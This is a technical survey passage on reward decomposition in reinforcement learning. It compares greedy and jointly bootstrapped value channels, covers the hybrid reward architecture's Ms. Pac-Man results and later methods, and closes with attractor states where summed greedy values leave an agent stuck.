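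Because of this equivalence, the agent also converges to the best overall policy under the same conditions on exploration and step sizes as ordinary Sarsa. Each channel needs a table that covers the full state, and all channels must share a discount factor and a step size. If the gain channel had a larger step size than the loss channel, new gains would affect the sum faster than new losses, and the agent would lean towards gains while it was still learning.

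One update in the original room, without reaching, shows the difference from greedy channels. Suppose the channels have already learned the values of grabbing and leaving, their estimates for waiting are both 0, and the step size is 0.5. The agent waits once, and the arbitrator then chooses to leave. The gain target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the loss target is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so the estimates for waiting become 0 and −0.5. With a greedy target, the gain estimate would be 4.5 and the sum for waiting would be 4.

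Two local Q-learning updates also add up, but to something else:

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)\leftarrow Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{+}(s',a')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{-}(s',a')-Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)\big]$$

An undivided agent could not calculate this target, because the target depends on how each total breaks down into gains and losses. The room shows that local Q-learning can lead to a policy that isn't optimal. Russell and Zimdars showed this with a different counterexample, as Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) recount in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*.

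### Learning from the jointly best action

Random exploration affects the values that Sarsa learns. Suppose the agent in the original room usually leaves, but one time in ten it picks at random, with equal probability, among grabbing, leaving and waiting, so it sometimes grabs the prize by accident. Sarsa then gives waiting a gain value of 0.31 and a loss value of −1.40, whereas the values would be 0 and −1 if the agent always left on the next step. The first pair is correct for an agent that will keep exploring, but not for one that will stop after training.

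Juozapaitis and colleagues needed the second kind of value because they wanted to explain the decisions of the finished agent. Reducing exploration during training doesn't solve the problem, they point out, because an explanation compares the chosen action with the rejected ones, and the agent has to try those to learn their values. They adapted an update that Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis had introduced in 2004 for teams of agents. Every channel bootstraps on the action with the largest summed value in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it:

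$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{k}Q_{k}(s',a'),\qquad Q_{k}(s,a)\leftarrow Q_{k}(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_{k}+\gamma Q_{k}(s',a^{+})-Q_{k}(s,a)\big]$$

This makes learning off-policy, as in Q-learning, but every channel now uses the same next action.

Laroche and colleagues prove that values of this kind give the best overall policy. Suppose learning has settled, so that each channel's values satisfy

$$Q_{k}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_{k}+\gamma Q_{k}(s',a^{+})\big]$$

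Adding these equations over the channels gives

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma Q_{\Sigma}(s',a^{+})\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\Sigma}(s',a')\Big]$$

The last step holds because $a^{+}$ is by definition the action with the largest sum. The result is the Bellman optimality equation for the total reward. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so $Q_{\Sigma}$ equals $Q^{*}$. The channels no longer maximise separately, so they don't add a bonus for disagreement to the task, as greedy channels do.

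The new target also repairs values that greedy channels have already learned. In the original room, waiting starts with a greedy gain value of 9 and a loss value of −1. If each update moves the estimates all the way to their targets, they change as follows:

| Updates | Gain value of waiting | Loss value of waiting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 8.10 | −1.90 | 6.20 |
| 2 | 7.29 | −2.71 | 4.58 |
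| 3 | 6.56 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 5.90 | −4.10 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 5.31 | −4.69 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 4.78 | −5.22 | −0.43 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At first, waiting has the largest sum, so both channels bootstrap on waiting again. The expected prize shrinks by a tenth with each update, and the losses build up. After six updates the sum falls below 0, which is the value of leaving. Both channels then bootstrap on leaving, and the seventh update gives waiting its correct value of −1, so the agent leaves the room. Back in the hall, entering is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the agent exits, which is worth 1.

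### Whether each channel's own value is correct

The sum of the jointly bootstrapped values converges because adding the channels' updates gives an ordinary Q-learning update for the total, so the standard proof applies. Convergence is harder to prove for the separate gain and loss values, because a small change in the total can switch the next action and change the separate values a lot. In the last row of the table, the sum changes by only 0.57, while the gain value falls by 4.78. Convergence proofs usually rely on each update bringing estimates closer together, and Juozapaitis and colleagues could not find such a property for the separate values early in learning. They proved that it appears after a finite number of updates, and that each channel then converges to its own share of the value of the optimal policy.

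Once the joint policy has stopped changing, the equation for each channel is the ordinary Bellman equation for evaluating that policy. The gain value of waiting in the room, for example, is 0 because an agent that waits once and then leaves receives no gains. Fatemi and Tavakoli seem to disagree. They write that in their more general method, which also bootstraps every channel on the jointly best action, a channel's value has no meaning of its own, such as the expected return from that channel's rewards. They are right that the value doesn't solve the channel's own control problem, and that it may not describe any behaviour while the policy is still changing.

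The channels have a single correct pair of values only if the arbitrator breaks ties consistently. Suppose the original room also offered a bargain with a gain of 5 and a loss of −5, which would tie with leaving at 0. Waiting would then have values of 0 and −1 if the arbitrator selects leaving, or 4.5 and −5.5 if it selects the bargain. Both pairs add up to −1, so the agent behaves equally well, but an explanation of its behaviour would be quite different.

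Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures, small enough that they could calculate the correct value of each part of the reward for whatever policy the agent had reached. They trained neural networks with targets based on one of three actions: the jointly best action, Sarsa's next action, or each channel's own best action. Networks trained with the first two targets learned the best policy, and their final separate values had almost no error. The Sarsa version did so even though about one action in ten stayed random, so its bias from exploration mattered little in this task. Networks trained on each channel's own best action failed to learn the best policy, and their values stayed far from the correct ones.

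A simulated moon landing gave the same ranking, with the two joint-policy versions landing safely and consistently. The task's designers had added extra rewards to guide learning, such as one for being close to the landing pad and one for flying slowly. The separate values, unlike the scores, showed that these rewards determined almost every decision, even near the ground, where the risk of a crash should have mattered most. This diagnosis depends on the values describing the agent's real policy.

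### Separate gain and loss values on a logarithmic scale

A later method, from van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli's *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), splits the reward exactly by sign, for a purely mathematical reason. The method is meant to help agents learn well with low discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.5, a gain of 1 is worth about 0.03 from five steps away and 0.001 from ten. The difference in value between a good action and a bad one therefore varies enormously from state to state, and a network that has to represent all these differences tends to lose the small ones. On a logarithmic scale, each extra step lowers the value by the same amount.

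Logarithms don't exist for negative numbers, so the method learns one value function for gains and another for the sizes of losses, and subtracts the second from the first. Both bootstrap on the action with the best difference between the two:

$$\tilde{a}=\arg\max_{a'}\big[Q_{\text{gain}}(s',a')-Q_{\text{loss}}(s',a')\big]$$

The average of different numbers' logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the numbers' average, so in a task with random outcomes, learning directly on the logarithmic scale would underestimate both gains and losses. The method avoids this by using two step sizes. One controls the averaging over random outcomes on the ordinary scale and must shrink to zero, and the other controls updates to the logarithmic estimate. When van Seijen and colleagues subtract the loss update from the gain update, they get an ordinary Q-learning update plus an error that shrinks to zero,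 so the combined values converge to $Q^{*}$.

They first tried the method on a row of 50 states with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other. Ordinary Q-learning with an approximate value function failed there at low discount factors, while the logarithmic version performed well at all of them. They then added the method to a standard deep learning agent. On six Atari games used for tuning, the logarithmic agent did best with a discount factor of 0.96 and the standard agent with 0.99. They compared the two agents at these settings on 55 games. Because the agents differed in the scale, the discount factor and the split, this comparison can't show how much the split contributed.

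In the row of states, the logarithm evened out the differences between actions in the gain values but not in the loss values, yet the agent still did well. The researchers suggest that an agent may have to travel far to reach a reward but can usually avoid a penalty in a few steps.

Fatemi and Tavakoli later extended the method to any number of channels, each with its own scale. In one of their examples, rewards between 0 and 100 go to one of three channels according to size. A reward of 40 enters the third channel as 0.4, and the arbitrator multiplies that channel's values by 100. This keeps the rewards within every channel between 0 and 1, which suits games like Ms. Pac-Man, where rewards range from 10 to 5,000. But the multiplication magnifies errors. If the third channel is wrong by 0.01, the total is wrong by 1, as much as the largest reward in the first channel.

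### Learning how gains and losses occur together

RD², which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses one network with a separate output for each source of reward. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare RD²'s target with that of the hybrid reward architecture. The two targets differ only in the next action they use. RD² takes the action with the largest sum across outputs, while the hybrid architecture, as Zhang and colleagues present it, takes the highest-valued action for each output separately.

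Zhang and colleagues use the same joint next action in their method, MD3QN, which learns the joint distribution of returns instead of an average for each source. Suppose one action brings a gain of 10 and a loss of −10 together half the time and nothing otherwise. Another brings either a gain of 10 or a loss of −10, with equal probability. Both actions have a gain value of 5 and a loss value of −5, but the first action's total return is always 0, while the second's is either 10 or −10. An agent that learns only average gains and losses can't distinguish between these actions.

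This makes no difference to an agent that maximises its average return. Zhang and colleagues include it because predicting more about the rewards may help the network learn a better representation of its situation. Their agent scored higher than the hybrid reward architecture on Atari games, but it both assumes a different next action and learns full distributions, so the result doesn't show which change helped. For control, their theory shows that the average total converges to the best value, but not that its division between sources converges. The simple proof for jointly bootstrapped channels has the same limit.

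### Channels in agents with a separate policy network

Many agents that control robots have continuous actions, such as the force on each joint, so they can't list every action and add up its channel values. Instead, they use an actor-critic design, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. The critic evaluates the actor's current policy, so splitting the critic produces joint-policy channels without a special rule for the next action.

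MacGlashan and colleagues give a general method for splitting the critic. The critic has one output for each part of the reward, each output learns from its own part, and the agent adds the outputs before it improves the policy. They apply the method to soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and treat that bonus as one more channel.

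The first version did badly partly because it took the minimum of each channel before summing them. Soft actor-critic keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate, since an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. Suppose one critic gives a gain value of 9 and a loss value of −4, and the other gives 7 and −1. Their totals are 5 and 6, so the cautious estimate should be 5. Taking the minimum separately for each channel gives 7 + (−4) = 3, which combines the gain from one critic with the loss from the other and matches neither total. Separate minimums made these channels underestimate, much as separate maximums make greedy channels overestimate. MacGlashan and colleagues corrected this by finding the critic with the lower total and using all of its values.

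Their other correction was for training adjustments to the shared network that improve one channel's predictions but worsen another's. They used a method that favours the channel that benefits least from each adjustment. With both corrections, the divided agent did slightly better overall than the undivided one across eight tasks, although its scores varied more. It did clearly better on a walking task with obstacles. Without the second correction, it did worse than every other version on a four-legged robot, because episodes rarely ended early and the few that did caused large errors in the values.

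The split is simpler in on-policy robot learning. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) train robots with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that learns from the current policy's recent behaviour. Each part of the reward has its own branch in the value network. The branch estimates how much of that reward the current policy will collect, and the agent reinforces actions that did better than the estimate. No branch takes a maximum over actions, so with equal weights the learning signals from the parts add up to the ordinary learning signal.

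Huang and colleagues vary the weights during training instead of keeping them equal. Every 100 rounds, a language model selects a weighting rule based on how well the robot is doing on each part. It also writes one additional reward before training starts. Across six simulated robots, the full system scored about 6.5% higher on average than the undivided algorithm. Without the additional reward, the average improvement was about 4.3%. The benefit therefore comes from the changing weights and the extra reward, both of which an agent using a plain sum would lack.

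A channel's value can also depend on only the dimensions of the action that influence its reward, as in *SLAC* (2025), which describes a method for training real robots. The robot first moves at random, and the method estimates from the data which dimensions affect which rewards. It then trains the robot's control of each dimension using only the rewards that dimension can affect. In a robot with wheels and an arm, for example, a penalty for dropping a cup need not change how the robot steers, provided that steering has no effect on the cup. This prevents the robot from learning accidental correlations, but if the estimate misses a real influence, the robot can't learn from it.

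Some reward functions are written as one formula with no obvious parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that explains the behaviour of industrial-style controllers, gives the reward function's code to a language model and prompts it to return the separate components, each with a name.

A sum can fail even without greedy channels if the agent rescales each part before adding. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) studies this problem in training models that process images and text. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to one question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group average. Suppose half the answers receive the gain and loss for grabbing, 10 and −12, and the other half receive those for leaving, 0 and 0. On total reward, grabbing scores −1 and leaving +1, so the model learns to leave. If the algorithm instead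 scores gains and losses separately, grabbing gets +1 for its gain and −1 for its loss, and leaving gets the reverse. Both add up to 0, so the model learns nothing.

The paper derives a limit on the gap between the two ways of scoring. Under this limit, the gap is small when the parts of the reward are nearly uncorrelated, there are few parts, or the group is large. Correlation is the main concern when gains and losses come from the same action. In the example, a larger group wouldn't help, because the separate scores cancel out however many answers there are.

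### What state abstraction costs

The proofs for joint-policy channels require every channel to receive the full state, which removes much of the reason for dividing the reward. In Pac-Boy, a channel for a single fruit would have to cover all $10^{28}$ states instead of 152. But a channel that receives only part of the state can't reliably predict the arbitrator's next action.

Another version of the room shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a guard is in the room on half of all days, the agent pays the fine only on those days, and a light in the hall shows whether the guard is there. Waiting and reaching are no longer options. On guarded days the agent would leave the room without the prize, so entering is worth 0 and exiting for 1 is better. On other days it can grab the prize without a fine, so entering is worth 9.

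The size of the prize doesn't depend on the guard, so state abstraction would give information about the guard only to the loss channel. The gain channel then learns the same value for entering whatever the light shows. If the agent enters equally often on both kinds of day, it collects the prize half the time, and that value settles at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The loss channel correctly gives entering a value of 0 every day, since the agent never grabs in front of the guard. The sum is therefore always 4.5, and the agent enters even on guarded days, when it should exit.

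The agent can also wrongly stay out. If exiting were worth 5 instead of 1, the same sum of 4.5 would keep the agent out of the room on unguarded days, when entering is worth 9. Both channels have learned accurate averages, and neither is greedy. The agent errs because the gain channel can't distinguish days when the arbitrator will take the prize from days when it won't.

This average also changes with the agent's behaviour. If the agent began to avoid the room on guarded days, the gain value of entering would rise from 4.5 towards 9, although nothing in the room had changed. The channel's learning target would therefore change whenever another channel's estimates changed. With the off-policy update, the channel would also have to estimate the jointly best action from its own part of the state. Laroche and colleagues show that the proof fails in this case, because the channels' separate estimates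 need not agree on one action, and the sum of their updates no longer contains the maximum of the total value.

Sometimes a channel can do without part of the state. Russell and Zimdars say that in some cases the channels' values need far fewer states and actions than the whole problem, though Laroche and colleagues object that their theory doesn't allow for channels with reduced states. The guard example suggests that a reduction is safe as long as the missing information doesn't affect the later choices that determine the channel's own reward. If the fine were 8 instead of 12, grabbing would be worth 2 even on guarded days, and the agent would always take the prize. The gain channel's value for entering would then be 9 every day, so the channel could get it right without seeing the light.

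Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Laroche and colleagues never saw their joint-policy channels fail to converge, and in Pac-Boy the agent came close to the best policy although each channel received only a small part of the state. Kropotov's results in a simplified version of Doom are more mixed. That agent has separate modules for tasks such as fighting, navigating and collecting items, each with a reduced state and a simple linear approximation of its values. It learned to play reasonably well but not perfectly, and Kropotov suspects that the modules were too simple. Training them separately and then fine-tuning them together was meant to save time, but the fine-tuning lowered performance.

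Greedy channels don't have this problem, because their targets depend only on their own rewards and their own part of the state. Laroche and colleagues prove that these channels converge even with state abstraction, provided that each channel's part of the state contains everything needed to predict how that part will change. In the guard example, though, a greedy gain channel would value entering at 9 every day. On guarded days, that error is twice as large as the joint-policy channel's.

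## Hybrid reward architecture: a suboptimal target that is easier to learn

Joint-policy channels give the arbitrator the right totals, but each channel has to predict the arbitrator's behaviour, which usually requires the full state. The hybrid reward architecture gives up the right totals so that its channels can stay small. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that the summed values would generally not be those of the best policy, but they bet that an agent would do better with a learnable, slightly wrong target than with a correct one it couldn't learn.

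### Training on a different value function

In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually both defines success and supplies the signal that the agent learns from. Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man*, a short introduction to the project, separates these two roles. The game score still measures success, but the agent can train on a different signal if that leads to good play sooner.

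The optimal value function can be hard to learn even in a simple task. Suppose an agent has to collect five fruits scattered over a grid. The optimal value of each square depends on the quickest route from there through all five fruits, so moving one fruit can change the best order and the value of every square. The value of a single fruit, considered separately, depends only on how far away it is. A network can learn several of these simple functions more easily than one complicated function.

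Van Seijen and colleagues call a target "consistent" if an agent that always picks the highest-valued action behaves optimally, and "semi-consistent" if such an agent behaves well but perhaps not optimally. A consistent target can differ from $Q^{*}$ as long as it gives the best action the highest value.

A year earlier, the group had made a similar trade in *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff, 2016), which divided one agent into several that communicate. They accepted a combined policy that would generally be worse than the best single-agent policy because it could be much easier to find. Each agent's best behaviour depended on the behaviour of the others, which were also still learning. To keep learning stable, the researchers let an agent learn as if the others followed a fixed policy, which in the simplest case was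 random.

### One network with many heads

The architecture is a neural network with a separate output layer, or head, for each part of the reward. The heads usually share the earlier layers. Head $k$ gives one value $Q_k(s,a)$ for each action, and the arbitrator adds the values of all $n$ heads. During training, each head has its own target $y_k$, and the network reduces the sum of the heads' squared errors:

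$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(y_k-Q_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The deep Q-network (DQN), used for comparison, calculates one error for the total. Suppose a gain head is 3 too high and a loss head is 3 too low. The total is correct, so DQN would change nothing. The hybrid architecture has a squared error of 9 + 9 = 18 and adjusts both heads. It therefore learns more from each step, provided the reward has already been split into gains and losses.

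Van Seijen and colleagues tried both greedy and random-policy targets. Summed greedy values have the fault shown in the room example. Random-policy values sum exactly to the value of behaving randomly, but the agent will rarely go on to behave that way.

### The cost of assuming random behaviour

In the original room, the agent chooses correctly with random-policy heads. The room is worth −1.43 under the random policy, so entering looks worth −1.29 and the agent exits. If the prize is raised from 10 to 14, grabbing has a net value of 2. The random-policy gain value of the room is then 14/2.1 = 6.67 and the loss value is −13/2.1 = −6.19, for a total of 0.48. Entering looks worth only 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.43, so the agent exits for 1, although entering and grabbing would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

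| Prize | Entering, random-policy heads | Entering, greedy heads | Entering, true best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.29 | 9 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.43 | 12.6 | 1.8 |

An agent that started inside the room would choose correctly, because the random-policy values there are 2 for grabbing, 0 for leaving and −0.57 for waiting. The agent chooses wrongly in the hall because the random-policy values there include steps it would never take, such as waiting or leaving without the prize.

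Greedy heads do far worse than random-policy heads. With a prize of 14, the greedy agent enters and waits forever, which gives a return of −9. It does the same for any prize between about 1.1 and 110. The random-policy agent chooses wrongly only for prizes between about 13.1 and 15.3, and in that range it still gets a return of 1.

An agent that acts on the correct values of some policy is also guaranteed to do at least as well as that policy, so an agent with accurate random-policy heads never does worse than random. Summed greedy values come with no such guarantee, and in the original room an agent that acts on them does much worse than random.

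A policy that is better than random can still be poor, especially near danger. In the version of the room with a pit and no fine, random-policy heads would assign entering a value of −11.9, so the agent would miss the safe gain. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) constructs an extreme case without losses. One first action gives an immediate reward of 3/4, and another leads to a reward of 1 if the agent then follows one exact sequence. With two actions and ten steps, a random agent completes that sequence with probability 1/512, so the second option has a value of about 0.002 and the agent chooses the 3/4.

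Acting on random-policy values works better in many other tasks. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) tested it in environments that sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking the one it chose. In more than half of them, it achieved at least 95% of the possible improvement from the worst return to the best.

The method is optimal for one class of tasks. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) considers language models that write an answer step by step and receive a reward only if it is correct. The random-policy value of a step is the probability that a random continuation ends in a correct answer. Any step with a value above zero can still lead to a correct answer, so a model that always takes the highest-valued step will reach one if it can. This argument fails when there are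 also losses, because losses on some continuations can cancel out gains on others, so a step that can lead to a good outcome may have a value of zero or less.

### Collecting fruit

Van Seijen and colleagues first compared the two targets on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. In each episode, five of these held a fruit worth +1, and the agent had up to 300 steps to collect them all. The hybrid agent had one head for each location. DQN used an identical network and differed only in calculating its error after summing the heads.

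The hybrid agent learned clearly better than DQN. It did best when its heads learned random-policy values, even though the sum of those values was the value of behaving randomly. DQN did best with the ordinary optimal target. A likely reason the random-policy heads did well is that their values fall steeply with distance. In a long corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, a greedy head's value for a fruit drops by 10% with each step away from it, while a random-policy head's value drops by 37%. Nearby fruits therefore count for more, and several distant fruits together have less influence on the agent.

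The researchers then supplied three kinds of knowledge in turn. They removed the inputs that each head didn't need, leaving the agent's position and one fruit. They identified the states in which a head's task was over. Finally, they had the agent learn how to reach every location, whether or not it held a fruit, so that all ten heads could learn from each step. Performance improved greatly, whereas DQN got worse with the same trimmed network.

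All the rewards in this task are gains, so no head has a reason to avoid what another one wants.

### Ms. Pac-Man

The Atari game Ms. Pac-Man was a much harder test. The player eats pellets in a maze and loses a life if she touches a ghost. Eating a power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for extra points. Microsoft estimates that the game has up to $10^{77}$ possible states.

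The hybrid agent scored 25,304 points from the game's fixed start and 23,770 from random points in games played by people, compared with human scores of 15,693 and 15,375. It trained for about 150 million frames. A3C, a standard deep learning agent that doesn't split the reward, trained for 800 million frames. Even when given the positions of the objects instead of raw pixels, A3C scored only 2,423 from the fixed start.

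The designers supplied more knowledge than object positions. They gave each pellet, fruit, ghost and blue ghost its own head, about 160 heads for each of the game's four mazes. The heads took their values from a separate set of nearly 1,800 value functions, one for each reachable location in each maze. Each function covered only about a thousand states, so the agent could store it as a table. The version that beat the human scores used no deep network.

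Each table gives a number between 0 and 1 for reaching its location, and the head multiplies that number by the reward for the object there. If the number for an action is 0.8, a pellet at that location adds 10 × 0.8 = 8 to the action's total. A ghost at the same location subtracts 800, because touching one carries a penalty of −1,000. The designers added this penalty themselves, since the game never takes points away. One reviewer of van Seijen and colleagues' paper asked whether −500 or −2,000 would have worked too.

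The ghost heads use a table for reaching the ghost, which makes every step towards it look harmful. This is closer to MaxPain's worst-case estimate, so the heads aren't greedy in this report's sense. A greedy loss channel would be calculated as if Ms. Pac-Man dodged the ghost on every later step, so it would show little danger until she was nearly trapped.

Microsoft announced in 2017 that its "divide-and-conquer method" had reached the maximum Ms. Pac-Man score of 999,990 points. That version had an extra head which stored any sequence of actions that had completed a level without losing a life. When the level recurred, this head gave the stored actions such high values that the arbitrator always selected them. This works because the game's apparent randomness is the same every time. Researchers usually vary the start by waiting for a random number of steps, but Ms. Pac-Man opens with a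 longer pause than that, so every game begins identically. The record therefore shows that the agent could memorise a fixed game, and the scores of 25,304 and 23,770 better measure what it had learned.

### When ghost values swamped the pellets

In the paper's appendix, van Seijen and colleagues describe a problem with adding the gains and losses directly. The agent's scores rose to about 10,000 points and then began to fall. When few pellets remained in a maze, their combined value was tiny compared with the value of the ghosts, so the agent prioritized keeping away from the ghosts over finishing the level.

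Suppose that moving left brings Ms. Pac-Man closer to the last pellet and raises the pellet's table value by 0.05, but also raises the value for a distant ghost by 0.01. The pellet adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the ghost subtracts 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The move would be worthwhile only with more than 20 such pellets on the left, which may be the case early in a level but never is at the end.

The fix was to rescale the summed gain values to between 0 and 1 and change the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10. If moving left then has a gain value of 1 and the alternative 0, the ghost penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 no longer stops the agent from moving left. But rescaling hides the size of the gain from the arbitrator, since the best direction can score 1 whether it leads to one pellet or fifty.

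The score of 25,304 came from this rescaled version, so it is not evidence that a plain sum of gains and losses works. The ghost heads made the future look too dangerous, whereas the greedy channels in the room made it look too good. A distant ghost counted against the agent even if the agent could easily have avoided it. A joint-policy loss channel would have counted only the ghosts that the agent was likely to run into.

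### How much the decomposition contributed

Reviewers raised the main objection before publication, when the method was still called Hydra. One doubted that splitting the reward had anything to do with the Ms. Pac-Man scores, and suspected that almost all of the benefit came from the memorised sequences. Another said the memory head "feels like a hack" and could probably beat the game if added to any agent.

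The agent reached its score of 25,304 without a memory head, so that head doesn't explain the score. It is harder to rule out that other hand-built knowledge helped. A3C's poor score shows that object positions alone weren't enough, but A3C had no location tables and no special heads to encourage exploration. No experiment on Ms. Pac-Man added these aids to an undivided agent, and it isn't obvious how to do so, because a table for reaching a location is useful only to an agent that values the object there separately. Van Seijen and colleagues count this as a strength of their design, since it can use knowledge that an undivided learner can't. That seems fair, but it means the Ms. Pac-Man result reflects the combined effect of decomposition and hand-built knowledge.

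The fruit experiment separates them better. Splitting the reward still helped when the network was the same and none of the three aids were used. The only additional information was which fruit each reward came from.

Results from raw pixels are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested the hybrid architecture on six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, where they separated the points for eating ghosts from the points for pellets. Their own method, MD3QN, matched or beat it on all six. On several games, MD3QN did no better than MMDQN, a similar method that learns the distribution of the undivided return, so the hybrid architecture can't have beaten MMDQN on those games either. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hybrid architecture learns only averages, but it gives no sign that splitting the reward makes up for not learning the distribution.

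One reviewer also proposed having every head bootstrap on the jointly best action. That would restore the correct total but undo most of the simplification, because the head for one pellet would again need information about all the other objects.

### Later scores on Ms. Pac-Man

Agents that learn from pixels, without split rewards or location tables, have since beaten the 2017 score. MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, made the largest improvement. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero scored 243,401 from the standard start and 230,650 from positions in human games, about ten times the hybrid agent's scores on the same two tests.

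The table below adds figures from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), for agents trained on 200 million frames, and from *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), for agents trained on a billion or more. Test conditions vary somewhat between the papers.

| System | Frames of training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | 150 million | 25,304 |
| PPO | 200 million | 7,041 |
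| Dreamer | 200 million | 24,079 |
| MuZero, short training | 200 million | 51,310 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 29,748 |
| LBC | 1 billion | 31,403 |
| Agent57 | 100 billion | 63,994 |
| MuZero, full training | 20 billion | 243,401 |

With a similar amount of experience, Dreamer nearly matched the hybrid agent without any hand-built knowledge of the game, and MuZero doubled its score. These papers list the human record as 290,090.

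Models built for many tasks score much lower. *JAT*, a generalist agent, averages 1,539 points. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raises this to 2,609 by adjusting the agent while it plays. On a wider set of Atari games, *AtariBench* (2026) finds that leading models that process images and text still lag behind agents trained for a single game.

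### Separate heads in later work

Researchers still use separate heads, but many have replaced the greedy target. In robotics, most split the critic of an actor-critic agent, so the values add up correctly. The heads are meant to make learning easier or to control how much each part of the reward counts.

Splitting the values this way doesn't reliably help. Huang and colleagues tested HD-PPO, an earlier descendant of the architecture that gives more weight to the parts of the reward that are growing fastest. It beat the undivided algorithm on four of six simulated robots and did worse on the other two, although the differences were often close to the variation between runs. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses the separate values to deal with conflict. When two parts of the reward would push the policy in opposing directions,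 its method removes the opposing component from the lower-priority part's gradient.

Other researchers split the value by goal. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) sums a value for each goal the agent still has to reach, so one small network can handle a sequence of any length. *VaDar* (2026) can use a network with one output per subgoal, in which what the agent learns about one subgoal can be used for the others.

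Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, apply the hybrid architecture to robot arms that learn from camera images. One head predicts the reward for completing the task, and the other predicts a reward for gripping the object, which includes a penalty for opening and closing the gripper. Both heads evaluate the current policy. The team had found that a single value network became unstable on noisy images from a real robot, and expected two simpler predictions to be easier to learn.

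After 160 minutes of training, average success on three real tasks was 75%, compared with 40% for the previous method. On the hardest task, moving a metal pot by its handle, success rose from 0% to 55%. But Li and colleagues also replaced the gripper's learning algorithm and trained the arm and gripper with a shared value network. They didn't test the system without the reward split.

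## How summed greedy values leave an agent stuck or exposed to harm

A slightly wrong target does little damage if the agent still behaves well. Summed greedy values are riskier because they overestimate most in states where the channels favour different actions. In the room, this error kept the agent waiting forever. Laroche and colleagues showed that agents can get stuck the same way in tasks without losses, and worked out some conditions under which they can't.

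### Attractors

Let $Q_k$ be the greedy action values of channel $k$. Laroche and colleagues call a state $s$ an attractor if

$$\max_{a}\sum_{k}Q_{k}(s,a)<\gamma\sum_{k}\max_{a}Q_{k}(s,a)$$

The left side is the largest summed value among the available actions. The right side is the summed value of doing nothing for one turn without penalty, which is the sum of each channel's best value, discounted by one step. A state is therefore an attractor exactly when the agent would choose to stay there if staying carried no penalty. The room is an attractor because 8 is less than 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting there carries a penalty of 1, which makes it slightly worse than staying without penalty, but it still looks better to the agent than leaving.

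In the simplest example, an agent can take one of two rewards, $r_1$ or $r_2$, or stay where it is for 0. Taking either reward ends the task. Each channel values staying as if its own reward came next, so staying wins when

$$\gamma(r_1+r_2)>\max(r_1,r_2)$$

With rewards of 10 and 6, the agent stays put at any discount factor above 10/16 = 0.625. At 0.9, staying looks worth 14.4, so the agent never takes the 10. With rewards of 10 and 1, the threshold is about 0.909, so at 0.9 the agent correctly takes the 10. The threshold is lowest, at 0.5, when the rewards are equal.

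Laroche and colleagues compare the stuck agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. Tossing a coin would save the donkey because its options are tied, but the agent's are not, since staying leads by 14.4 to 10. If the agent picked a random action one time in ten, it would reach a reward after 15 steps on average. It would learn nothing from this, because each channel's values were already correct for that channel, and it would stay put again the next time.

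Attractors also occur in navigation. Suppose the player in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruits and ghosts, stands just north of a wall, with one fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Pushing against the wall leaves the player in place, so its summed value is $3\gamma^2$. Moving towards one fruit takes the player a step further from the other two, so its summed value is $\gamma+2\gamma^3$. Pushing against the wall has the higher value at any discount factor above 0.5. At 0.9 the values are 2.43 and 2.36, and this small difference is enough to keep the player pushing against the wall forever.

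An agent can get stuck even if it has to keep moving. An earlier version of the paper by Laroche and colleagues places the agent in an open square of four cells with eight fruits around it. From any cell, two fruits are one step away. At a discount factor of 0.9, eating either of them has a summed value of 6.21, while moving to a neighbouring empty cell has a value of 6.50. The same values apply in every cell, so the agent keeps moving around the square and never eats.

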